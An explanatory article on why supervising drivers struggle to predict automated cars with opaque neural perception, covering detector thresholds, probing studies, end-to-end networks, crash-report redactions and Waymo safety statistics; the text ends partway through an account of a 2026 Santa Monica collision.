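# How people predict what an automated car will do when its neural perception is opaque

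## What does a person need to know to predict an automated car?

An automated car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for some or all of a journey. It uses neural networks, programs that have learned from examples, to estimate what is around it from camera images and other sensor readings. Many of these cars still need a person to supervise them. For example, a driver travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway with the automation on might see a truck stopped in the lane ahead. She has to decide whether the car has detected the truck and will brake in a moment, or whether she must brake herself.

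She could wait to see whether the car brakes, but it gets closer to the truck while she waits. Suppose a car that has detected the truck slows at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. It needs about 129 metres to stop, so it should begin braking at that distance. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes twice as hard, she needs about 106 metres. The car covers the 23 metres between those two points in 0.8 seconds, so she has only that long to notice that it is not slowing down. If she takes 2.5 seconds to react, she has to start reacting before the car is due to brake. These figures are illustrative, but with any plausible figures she does better if she can predict what the car will do than if she has to watch what it does.

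### Who has to predict, and how soon

The driver in this scene is doing supervised driving, or Level 2 on the scale that SAE International, an engineering association, sets out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). The scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation wherever a human could drive). At Level 2 the car handles both steering and speed while a human driver supervises continually and intervenes when needed. SAE International's 2021 edition called this "partial driving automation", which didn't mention the human's job. That job is now common. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* gives a penetration rate of 70.5 per cent for Level 2 systems in Chinese passenger vehicles, from ministry data released in July 2026.

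*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the driver's job in the newest systems, which can drive a whole city trip to a chosen destination. The driver watches the road, keeps track of what the car is doing and stays ready to take over instantly if it hesitates or behaves unexpectedly. She therefore has to keep predicting the car's next few seconds, even though on most trips she doesn't need to take over.

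At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road and has to drive only after an alert or an evident malfunction. Under an older edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), the system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it prompts her to take over. The car is supposed to detect when it reaches its limits, but it can alert her only if it detects that something is wrong. If it fails to detect a truck, it may give no alert. An error that comes with no warning to the driver is called a silent failure, and a driver who is reading a book has no way to predict one.

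In driverless operation (Level 4), nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within set places and conditions. During testing, though, a company may put a safety driver in the vehicle, a trained employee who takes over when the car makes a mistake. Nebot and Berrio Perez recount that when Tesla began its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, this employee sat in the passenger seat. Safety drivers have as little time to react as the supervising driver on the motorway, and they work with systems that are still being tested.

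A remote assistant answers a driverless car's questions or suggests a path, usually without steering. If the car has stopped to ask, the assistant may have more time to think, but has the less direct task of predicting what the car will do with the answer. For example, an assistant who tells the car it may pass a parked van needs to predict whether the car will also notice a cyclist coming round the van. The industry has begun to treat remote assistance as a job with its own qualifications. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, issued a voluntary guide to training and assessing remote assistants, which AVSC (2026) presents as a common baseline for companies that run Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles.

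An SAE level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the moment, so the same car can require constant supervision on one road and none on the next. A person therefore has to know which feature is running before predicting anything else. The standard also defines a person's "role" by what the design expects of them, so a driver who has stopped watching the road at Level 2 still has the role of supervisor.

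### From sensors to steering

When people ask whether the car has "seen" the truck, they are asking about several steps at once. In the classical design that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, separate pieces of software do these steps in order. Cameras, radar and laser scanners (lidar) collect raw data, and a localisation step places the car on a map. The perception system then finds and classifies objects, marks where the car can drive, and estimates where everything is and how fast it is moving. A prediction module forecasts how other road users will move over the next several seconds. A planner chooses a path for the car, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

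The perception step determines what information the later steps have. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) describes the purpose of perception as building a conceptual representation of the world that captures the facts relevant to the task. For a pedestrian, these include posture, size, movement and current activity. Someone also has to define "pedestrian", and the paper defines one as a person within a road who is neither in a vehicle nor riding. Asking whether the car has detected a pedestrian therefore means asking, more narrowly, whether its representation contains an entry of the right kind, in the right place, with roughly the right speed.

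Any step in this chain can explain why the car does not brake for the truck when our driver expects it to. Low sun may wash the truck out of the camera image. The perception system may detect a large shape but place it in the neighbouring lane. The forecast may wrongly predict that the truck will pull away. Or every earlier step may go well and the planner may brake later than she would have. For the first second or so, she cannot tell these four cases apart, because the car keeps going in each. The opposite error, phantom braking, is braking for an object or danger that is not there, and it can also start at more than one step.

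Even the first step is hard for her to judge, because she can see the sun and the truck but not what reaches the camera. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (2025) sorts the causes of perception problems by whether they lie in the sensing machine, its environment or the target. Glare involves all three, since it depends on the camera, the sun and the surface of the vehicle ahead.

Many newer cars merge these steps in an end-to-end network, a single trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path, or directly into steering and acceleration, with no hand-written steps between. Designers train the whole network at once, so driving errors adjust every part of it, including how it processes the raw image, and it learns whatever internal representation best serves the driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the commercial turning point to Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released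 in 2024, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network. Some end-to-end designs keep recognisable modules for perception and planning and train them jointly. Others may have no single place that records "truck, stationary, 120 metres", and in that case even an engineer may struggle to tell whether the car failed to detect the truck or failed to brake for it.

### How people predict other drivers

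Drivers predict one another's behaviour without needing to know about optics or brains. *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior* (Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke, 2018) summarises earlier research which found that drivers rely on traffic rules, the design of the road and the behaviour of other road users. Their past experience of similar situations affects how they interpret that behaviour.

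This relies on a more general habit, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. To predict what someone will do, a person asks what they want and believe, then works out what it would be sensible for them to do. For example, a person expects the driver in front to brake because he wants to get home safely and can see that a truck is blocking the lane. Working out what another human believes takes almost no effort here, because both have the same kind of eyes and are looking at the same road. Each can start from their own view and adjust it if the other has a blocked line of sight or a phone in their hand.

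Attributing beliefs and desires to a machine helps people predict some machines but not others. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, use two examples from the philosophy of mind. Saying that a thermostat "wants" the room at 73 degrees and "knows" that it has cooled overnight predicts nothing that a plain account of the thermostat would not. With a chess computer, Dennett argued, there is practically no other way to predict its moves. Thellman and Ziemke stress that whether such talk is useful is a separate question from whether the machine has a mind, and that researchers had hardly tested its usefulness for robots. We can therefore speak of a car's perceptual beliefs, meaning what it takes to be present around it based on what it has sensed, without implying that it has an inner life.

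People attribute purpose to automated vehicles when they explain the vehicles' behaviour (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025, *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*). Petrovych and colleagues showed 49 people captioned images of a car in eight situations, such as giving way at a crossing. One group saw a driver at the wheel and the other saw nobody there. The two groups rated the car's behaviour as about equally intentional on a seven-point scale (4.32 with a driver, 4.42 without).

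The raters agreed less with one another about the driverless car than about the human driver. On a measure where 1 is full agreement, their ratings of intention scored 0.96 for the human driver and 0.80 for the driverless car. When they rated how plausible it was that somebody or something in the car's surroundings had caused the behaviour, agreement fell from 0.64 to about zero. That question comes closest to asking what the car had responded to. However, the groups were small, the near-zero estimate has a very wide margin of error, and four of the 23 people in the driverless group had not noticed that the driver was missing. The raters also did not have to predict anything. The results hint that people readily read purpose into a driverless car but disagree about what caused its behaviour.

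### The perceptual belief problem

In the truck example, the intentional stance works well until its middle step, working out what the car believes. We know the car's goal, because its makers built it to avoid collisions, and it will very probably brake if it has detected the truck. The doubt is about whether it has. Thellman and Ziemke named this difficulty in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*: people cannot reliably judge what a robot knows about the objects and events in their shared physical environment. They call the problem significant, difficult and unique to dealings with robots, and argue that no explanation of a robot's behaviour will help much unless people can make this judgement.

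*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) points out that robots have diverse senses that their appearance usually does not reveal, so people don't know when a robot's perception will differ from a human's, or how. In its experiments, most people defaulted to assuming that a robot perceives as a human does. A general warning that "the car sees differently" would not solve this, because drivers still wouldn't know whether the car sees more or less than they do in a given situation. Some owners already have a theory, recorded in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), that the car's senses are better than a human's in some respects and worse in others.

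Knowing the car's overall accuracy is also not enough, because two observers can each miss one object in a hundred and miss entirely different ones. Researchers measure this with error consistency, the extent to which two observers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. When error consistency between driver and car is low, what the driver sees is a poor guide to what the car will detect, however accurate both are.

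The case for applying this concept from social robotics to cars rests more on the driver's task than on the robot experiments, because a supervising driver has to guess what the car has detected whether or not it looks human. Participants in those experiments watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot whose head and eyes may encourage people to assume it sees as they do. Thellman and Ziemke say they do not know whether the results hold for all robots, though they see little reason why they should not. In *Understanding Social Robots*, Ziemke (2023) applies the underlying point specifically to automated vehicles, arguing that a machine can share a physical environment with people without sharing their perceptual world.

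### Rules, track records and unfamiliar situations

People could predict older machines without guessing. Early cruise control held a set speed, within a range that the manual could state, and did not respond to traffic. A driver who knew this could predict that it would not slow down for a stopped truck. As with the thermostat, the driver did not need to attribute beliefs to it, because its rule was short enough to learn.

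A learned perception system comes with no such rule. Its maker can publish how many trucks it detected in a test and can warn of glare or snow. But nobody can give the driver a rule that separates the trucks it will detect from those it will miss, because the network developed its own way of recognizing trucks during training. This is the main source of opacity, which means that a person cannot tell from a system's design or output why it did something or what it will do next.

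The closest thing to a stated range is the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, began in Austin with a fixed service area and widened it as its data confirmed that the cars could handle local traffic. A person who knows this boundary knows where the car should be competent, but not whether it will detect a particular object inside the boundary, such as a stopped truck.

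Instead of a rule, people use a mental model, a working idea of what a system can and cannot do. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, say these models risk being wrong because people learned to build them on other living beings. Preconceptions can also outweigh what the dashboard shows. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) watched drivers use several kinds of automation and found errors that included confusion about which mode was on. They traced much of the misuse to what the drivers had assumed beforehand, regardless of the interface.

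A person can also ignore beliefs and predict from the car's past behavior. If the car has braked for the last fifty stopped vehicles, it will probably brake for the next. In ordinary traffic, this may be the best method a driver has. It is especially tempting with cars whose networks learned by copying human drivers, because, as Nebot and Berrio Perez note, these cars merge, yield and keep their lane in ways that feel natural. They add that a network trained only by imitation can struggle with rare cases, which is why developers go on to train it on unusual and simulated scenes. They expect this to help a good deal, but the driver still has no list of the cases that the training covered.

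A car's past behavior is a useful guide only to the extent that the present situation resembles the past ones. A situation may be unfamiliar because it differs from those the network was trained on, or because it differs from those in which the person has watched the car. A driver who has never seen her car meet a horse and cart may grab the wheel unnecessarily, even if the training data included thousands of them. But if the car approaches a stopped tanker so polished that it mirrors the sky, and the training data included hardly any like it, the tanker looks to her like the fifty other trucks she has seen the car meet. She has no sign that her experience of the car is no longer a guide.

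## Why can a network's errors not be read off its design?

The engineers who built the car could not have warned its driver about the mirror-polished tanker either, unless one of them had happened to test something like it. They know every step of the calculation that turns a camera image into a detected truck, and can print every number in it. But the computer runs the same steps whether it detects a truck or misses it, so the engineers can't tell from the steps alone which trucks it will miss.

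### How a truck becomes an object in the computer

A camera image reaches the computer as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue. A network called a detector finds and labels objects in this grid. Its first layer multiplies the numbers in each small patch by stored values, called weights, and adds up the results. With suitable weights, the sum is large wherever the patch contains, say, a horizontal edge. The next layer does the same with the first layer's sums, and so on through many layers, each drawing on a wider part of the image. At the end, every location in the image has a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called features, that summarise what surrounds it.

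The last layers use these features to calculate a box where an object might be and a score between 0 and 1 for each label on a fixed list, such as truck or pedestrian. They usually calculate almost the same box for the same truck at neighbouring locations, so a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily. This step occasionally deletes the box for a real object, for example when two people walk close together.

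Lidar supplies a list of points in space instead of a grid of pixels. A typical detector divides the space around the car into small cells and summarises the points in each cell as features. The remaining steps are much the same, except that the boxes are three-dimensional.

Most of the boxes lie on road, hedge or sky and have scores near zero. Engineers therefore set a threshold below which the software discards boxes. A tracker then links the remaining detections across frames. It estimates where each known object should appear in the next frame, matches new boxes to those positions and calculates each object's speed from its movement. Because single frames are noisy, a tracker typically ignores a new object until the detector has found it several times.

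In an invented example, a detector gives a stopped truck scores of 0.62, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.38 in successive frames. The detection threshold is 0.5, and the tracker confirms an object after three detections in a row.

| Frame | Score | Above 0.5? | Detections in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 0.41 | no | 0 |
| 3 | 0.55 | yes | 1 |
| 4 | 0.38 | no | 0 |

The count never gets past one, so the planner receives no report of a truck, although a person would see one in all four frames. If the detector processes ten frames a second and the scores keep alternating, the planner will still have no report of the truck after eight frames, or 0.8 seconds, which is how long the driver on the motorway had to notice that her car was not slowing down.

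With a threshold of 0.35, all four detections would have counted and the tracker would have confirmed the truck in the third frame. A rule requiring two detections in any three frames would also have confirmed it. But both changes would cause the tracker to confirm more shadows and overhead signs as obstacles, which makes phantom braking more likely, and engineers have to choose one setting for many scenes. The result also depends on earlier frames. Trackers usually keep a confirmed object through a few missed frames, so the same four scores might be enough to keep tracking a truck that was confirmed five seconds earlier.

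Real systems often combine several sensors and use more forgiving rules than this one, but they still have to turn fluctuating scores into a decision. Changing labels can do as much harm as changing scores. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the test car's software ignored a pedestrian's earlier movement whenever it changed her label.

### Why the boundary has no short description

A training program, not a person, set the detector's weights. People drew boxes around the trucks in a large set of images, and the program adjusted the weights slightly, many times, to bring the detector's output closer to those boxes. This produced a boundary between the images in which a truck scores above 0.5 and those in which it scores below.

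In a common design, the detector's final step is to take a weighted sum, *z*, of the features and convert it into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). A sum of zero gives a score of 0.5. The four invented scores correspond to sums of 0.49, −0.36, 0.20 and −0.49, so a slight change in the light or the viewing angle is enough to move the truck across the boundary.

The errors are hard to predict because each feature in the sum depends on many of the numbers in the image, and a colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about 6.2 million. A dark gap under the trailer may make up for low contrast against the sky in one image but not in another. An engineer could find that the detector tends to miss white trucks in low sun, but it would still detect some of those and miss some grey trucks at noon. To state exactly which trucks it misses, the engineer might have to write out the whole network.

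Utesch, Brandies and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars* that situations that look identical to a person can look very different to a machine. They explain that the network always gives the same output for exactly the same input, but real sensor data are so noisy that the car can seem to behave at random.

Scores can be badly misleading for inputs far from the training data. Training fits the weights only to the examples, so the formula may be wrong elsewhere, but it still returns a score, often an extreme one. If an unfamiliar object produces a familiar pattern of features at twice the usual strength, the sum also doubles, leaving aside any constant term. A sum of 2 gives a score of 0.88, a sum of 4 gives 0.98 and a sum of 8 gives 0.9997. Strongly negative sums give scores near 0, so the polished tanker could get a truck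 score of 0.001 because its surface produces strong features of open sky. Engineers call this overconfidence, but the score measures only how far the features lie from the boundary, and they can lie far from it even when the training data held nothing similar.

Engineers can partly remedy this problem by calibrating a detector, which means adjusting its scores so that, for instance, about 80 per cent of the detections scored at 0.8 in a test set are correct. The adjusted scores can be relied on only for scenes like those in the test set. Engineers can also add a monitor that flags unusual inputs, but it needs its own threshold and will miss some unusual scenes.

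### What engineers can learn from tests

With ordinary software, a reviewer can read the source code and look for the line that would cause an accident. Utesch and colleagues explain that this fails for a neural network because the code describes how the network learns, while the logic it applies to traffic is in its weights. They therefore propose studying the car's behaviour, much as psychologists study people without reading their brains. Experimenters could vary one thing at a time and build a model of how the system responds. They could also attack the system to find its weak points, or run it in ordinary cars without letting it control them and compare its choices with the drivers'. Finally, the system could drive in real traffic under supervision.

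Such tests let an engineer replay a recorded scene, find the frame in which the score fell and check whether a retrained network does better. They also support statistical claims. If a detector finds all of 3,000 test trucks, its makers can be about 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, provided that the test trucks are a fair random sample of those on the road. The detector could still miss the polished tanker, and its makers can't tell from this figure whether it will.

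Engineers cannot test every combination of conditions. Ten conditions, such as sun height, rain and vehicle colour, with five settings each, give 9.8 million combinations. According to Utesch and colleagues, tools that generate difficult inputs or highlight what influenced a classification have a similar limit. These tools add to the list of known cases, but do not predict whether a network can handle a whole type of situation.

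Utesch and colleagues emphasise that society licenses human drivers after a short test, even though nobody can inspect their brains either. This is a fair argument for behavioural testing, but the human test works because the examiner can assume so much about the candidate. A learner has 16 to 21 years of experience of moving about in the world and can usually generalise from a few situations. A network that passes the same test might fail on a variation that no examiner would think to try. Utesch and colleagues accept that the test would need adapting, and they propose four methods as a start.

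### Looking inside the network

Engineers can also look for a particular fact in the network's activations, the numbers that its layers produce as it processes an image. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* with five models that take an image and a question and answer in words. They tested one of the models in two versions, and all five are small enough that a car's computer might run them. Developers have begun to use models of this kind to make high-level driving decisions or to drive directly.

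Researchers used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one fact, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which of a truck's indicators was flashing. For each layer of the network, they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the fact from a weighted sum of the layer's activations. If the probe is accurate on new images, the layer encodes the fact in an easily readable form.

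The presence of a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was almost perfectly readable at 5 to 20 metres and less so at 30 to 50. The indicator was readable only at short range. From 20 metres outwards, the model's image-processing part kept too little information to tell left from right. A pedestrian's walking direction was hard to recover from the final layers at any distance. The study went up to 50 metres, less than half the distance at which the car in the motorway example has to start braking, though a truck is much larger than a pedestrian.

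In some cases the probe could read the fact from the last layer even though the model gave the wrong answer. At 5 metres, one model did little better than chance at identifying which indicator was on, although a probe of its final activations was nearly always right. Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish perceptual failure, in which the model has not encoded the fact in readable form, from what they call cognitive failure, in which it has encoded the fact but does not use it to answer. A person watching from outside would see the same mistake in both cases, but better image processing might fix a perceptual failure, while a cognitive failure may call for different training.

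A probe might pick up an incidental feature of the simulated images. To check this, the researchers altered the activations along the direction the probe had found. A model that had described a person crossing a country road then described the road without the person, which suggests that the model uses that direction. Probes trained on simulated scenes also detected pedestrians about 5 metres away in real photographs, with 82 to 98 per cent accuracy. The researchers did not test the probes for indicators or walking direction on real photographs.

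The study used a linear probe, which can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Larger models may also behave differently, and answering a question in words is not the same as braking. Still, the study complicates the idea of a car's perceptual belief. If the activations encode "truck ahead" but no later step in the calculation uses that information, the question "has the car seen the truck?" has no plain yes or no answer. Probing also requires an engineer to choose a fact in advance and collect labelled examples of it, so it cannot list errors that nobody has thought of.

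### What end-to-end networks change

When a car built from separate modules fails to brake, an engineer looking for the reason can start with the tracker's list of confirmed objects. An end-to-end network may keep no such list. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, though, high-performing models still predict some outputs that people can interpret, including which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, how things are moving, and what road features such as signs and lanes mean. Occupancy is useful for unfamiliar objects because the network can mark a space as filled without having a label for what fills it.

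The driver's screen usually shows small vehicles around her own and a line for the planned path. In a modular car whose screen and planner use the same object list, a truck missing from the screen is also missing from the planner's input. But in an end-to-end car, designers can add extra layers that produce the drawn objects, while other layers compute the driving path from the shared features. The two outputs will often go wrong together, since they share most of the network, but either can be right when the other is wrong. The car may therefore fail to brake for a truck on the screen, though the driver might reasonably expect it to. A maker could even run a separate network just for the display.

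Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour these systems, call the screen a bridge between car and supervisor and argue that it builds trust. They do not say which arrangement Tesla, Rivian or NVIDIA uses, so it is unclear from their account whether the car uses the objects drawn on the screen to decide how to drive. The planned path is a better guide to the decision because it is closer to the decision itself. However, a line running straight towards a stopped truck may look the same whether or not the car is about to slow down.

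In its investigation PE25012, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts 18 complaints and one media report about Teslas at red lights with Full Self-Driving engaged. The allegations include failing to stop fully and failing to detect and display the correct state of the signal. If a car displayed the wrong light and also drove wrongly, that would be consistent with a single error affecting both, but the allegations are unverified and cannot show how the software connects the display to the driving.

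Newer versions also use information that a display of objects can't show. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 14 of Full Self-Driving is roughly 30 times the size of version 12, uses sound from microphones and keeps a compressed record of the last several seconds. A car could therefore slow down for a siren, or for something that has since passed out of view. They can cite only reports about version 14's internal structure, which say it may contain several specialised networks and a component that chooses among them.

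Other makers have disclosed more. Rivian has said that its end-to-end network takes input from 11 cameras, five radars and a laser scanner. NVIDIA has released its driving model Alpamayo, which has about 10 billion parameters, as open source. NVIDIA also pairs its end-to-end network with a conventional rule-based system, and a monitor switches control to that system if the network's confidence drops. This should help when the network's confidence falls as it ought to, but if the network is wrong about the tanker and its confidence stays high, the monitor may not switch. Separate research covers methods for explaining a planner's decisions, but an explanation after the event would come too late for the driver.

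### Secrecy, lack of training and the network itself

The makers could explain some of this if they chose to, but not all of it. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate company or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which people apply them. Burrell was writing about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, but all three causes apply to cars.

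Even an engineer with full training and full access to the system cannot state the rule that separates the trucks it detects from the ones it misses. Anyone with the expertise can inspect the open-source Alpamayo, but its 10 billion parameters do not describe what it will miss. Other gaps in knowledge can be fixed by training or disclosure. A short lesson can teach a driver that her car relies on cameras alone, and a maker that knows its system fails more often at a certain kind of junction can publish that information.

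Complexity is different from opacity. The thousands of lines of hand-written code that Tesla replaced in version 12 were complex, but an engineer with enough time could have traced a braking command back to a line that somebody wrote for a reason. Each operation in a neural network is simpler, mostly multiplying and adding, but the network is opaque because no single weight corresponds to a reason for what the car does.

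Two crashes in October 2025, each of which killed the driver of a Tesla, show how secrecy adds to this problem. On the evening of 6 October, a lorry hit a 2020 Model 3 from behind after it had stopped in a live lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. The Florida Highway Patrol could not explain why the car had stopped. Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup truck hit another 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

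US rules require makers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. The news site Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (2026), Tesla listed the system's status in the Florida crash as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Tesla blacked out the account of the crash, the software version and whether the road lay within the system's approved operating area. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the car was running Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. Electrek made the match itself, using the city, month, vehicle and time of the crash. Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died* notes that Tesla did not respond to its questions.

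Nobody has established the cause of either stop. Phantom braking is an obvious candidate because Tesla has a history of complaints about it. But in the Florida crash, the driver may have had a medical emergency, as Electrek acknowledges. The "Verified Engaged" status doesn't establish the cause either. It covers the 30 seconds before impact, and the driver may have taken over in that time, as UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* explains about a later crash in New Jersey.

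Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla has redacted the account of what happened in 99.9 per cent of its crash reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none. Tesla files about 85 per cent of all such reports, but Lambert believes that its cars also cover the most assisted miles, so this share alone is not evidence that its system is worse. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator that approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 sealed its safety review at Tesla's request.

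Tesla's records might well show whether each car stopped itself or was stopped by its driver. Other owners could then learn whether to expect the same on a similar road. If the records showed that a car had braked for something that wasn't there, Tesla's engineers would still have to work out what in the image had produced the false object and which other roads might produce it again.

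## Where does the car see better than a person, and why does that surprise people?

In the dark, a car with radar and lidar can detect an unlit object well before its driver can, so it can brake sooner. This makes the car safer but harder to predict, because the driver judges what it will do from what she can see herself. A car that stops for no apparent reason may have made an error, or it may have detected something that nobody else there could see.

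### Eyes, cameras, radar and lidar

*Sensor Fusion* (Schoettle, 2017) compared human sight with the three main sensors of automated cars. Its figures are approximations for a hypothetical car of that time. Sensors have changed since, so the figures serve here as a historical baseline.

| | Human eyes | Radar | Lidar | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1,000 m or more by day, 75 m at night on low beams | 250 m | 200 m | 150 m with one lens, 100 m or less with two |
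| Horizontal field of view | 120° for both eyes together | 15° to 90° per unit | up to 360° | 45° to 90° per camera |
| Finest angle it can resolve | 0.02° | 0.5° to 5° | 0.1° | varies widely |
| Estimating distance | fair | good | good | fair |
| Recognising what an object is | good | poor | fair | good |
| Working in the dark | poor | good | good | fair |

Radar and lidar work in the dark because they send out their own radio waves or laser light. They measure distance by how long the echo takes to return, which is less than a millionth of a second for an object 100 metres away. A person needs light to see the object and has to estimate its distance from cues such as how large it looks. Cameras need light too, so a car that relies on cameras alone has less of an advantage at night than one with lidar.

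Eyes still resolve the finest detail. At 100 metres, the angles in the table correspond to about 3.5 centimetres for the eye, 17 centimetres for lidar and anything from 90 centimetres to almost 9 metres for radar. Radar can therefore detect something ahead and measure how far away it is, but gives little indication of what it is.

By day, people can also see further than the sensors. Schoettle describes a case where another vehicle approaches from the side at 65 km/h and will hit the car unless the car stops. A person with a clear view could see that vehicle at least 7 seconds before the collision, and the lidar would detect it just under 6 seconds before. But the automated car needs less time to stop than a human driver does, so both have roughly 4 seconds to spare.

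The car needs less time mainly because it reacts faster. For an unexpected hazard, Schoettle assumes a reaction time of 1.6 to 2.5 seconds for a human driver and 0.5 to 0.75 seconds for the car. The two faster times differ by 1.1 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 31 metres. The human times come from published research. Schoettle found no published data for automated cars and estimated their times after talking to people who knew the technology.

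A car with enough sensors can also watch every direction at once, while its driver has to turn her head and the pillars beside the windscreen block part of her view. Storsæter, Pitera and McCormack (2020), in *The automated driver as a new road user*, list this larger field of view and sensitivity to a much wider range of electromagnetic radiation among the main differences between automated and human drivers. They add that the two interpret what they sense in different ways, so a driver who knew everything the sensors detected would still not know how the car interpreted it.

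Large obstructions block cameras, radar and lidar much as they block human sight. People have a slight advantage here because they can sometimes look through the windows of the vehicle next to them.

### What crash records show

If better senses and faster reactions help on the road, driverless cars should crash less often than people, and the best evidence is that Waymo's do. The strongest independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. The underlying rates for 2021 to 2024 were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to the news site Smart Cities Dive.

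The Waymo rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. Collision Repair Mag reports that it was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and 35 per cent below in San Francisco, but 4 per cent above it in Austin. The Austin result means little, because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, people would have had about two crashes in that distance. The study also left out interstates and freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate, so it does not cover the kind of road where our driver met the stopped truck.

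Companies must report much smaller collisions than the police usually hear about, so the researchers had to judge which of the companies' crashes were comparable with those of human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that they judged only 22 per cent of 736 crashes across all companies likely to be police-reportable. A stricter or looser judgement would have changed the crash rate.

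Waymo's own staff have written much of the other research. In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) analysed eleven types of crash over 56.7 million driverless miles. They took their human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. According to the website Human Progress, the results included 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians and 93 per cent fewer involving a single vehicle. Waymo has an obvious interest in such findings, but the IIHS study also found reductions, of 85 per cent in single-vehicle crashes and 81 per cent in injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

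Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with people driving recent models with driver assistance, so the age of the average human-driven car explains little of the gap.

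A low crash rate shows that the whole system performs well, but not how much of that is due to perception. Teoh pointed out in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the institute knows, don't speed. A car would have these advantages even if its senses were no better than those of a sober, attentive person. The reduction in crashes at intersections could come from watching every direction at once, obeying traffic signals more reliably, or both.

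Results split by light and manoeuvre should reveal more about perception, but they are harder to interpret. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving driverless or driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers. The automated vehicles had lower odds of an accident in most matched situations, but their odds were 5.25 times those of human drivers at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times in turns.

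The dusk figure is surprising for cars with lidar and radar, which need no daylight. But the sample includes driver-assisted cars, many of which have no lidar. The comparison is also based on accidents rather than miles driven, so a fleet that did more of its driving at dusk would tend to produce the same pattern. The figure is a reason not to assume that cars that can sense in the dark are safer in poor light, but it does not show that their perception fails in those conditions.

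The turning result seems to conflict with a finding in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven vehicles. This comparison requires no mileage figures, so it can include every company. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. However, Jang used a language model to sort the crash reports, and a check without the model did not confirm the result under every weighting of the human data. Jang also notes that the two studies address different questions about different sets of vehicles, so both could be right.

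### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned left, empty, into the next street. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

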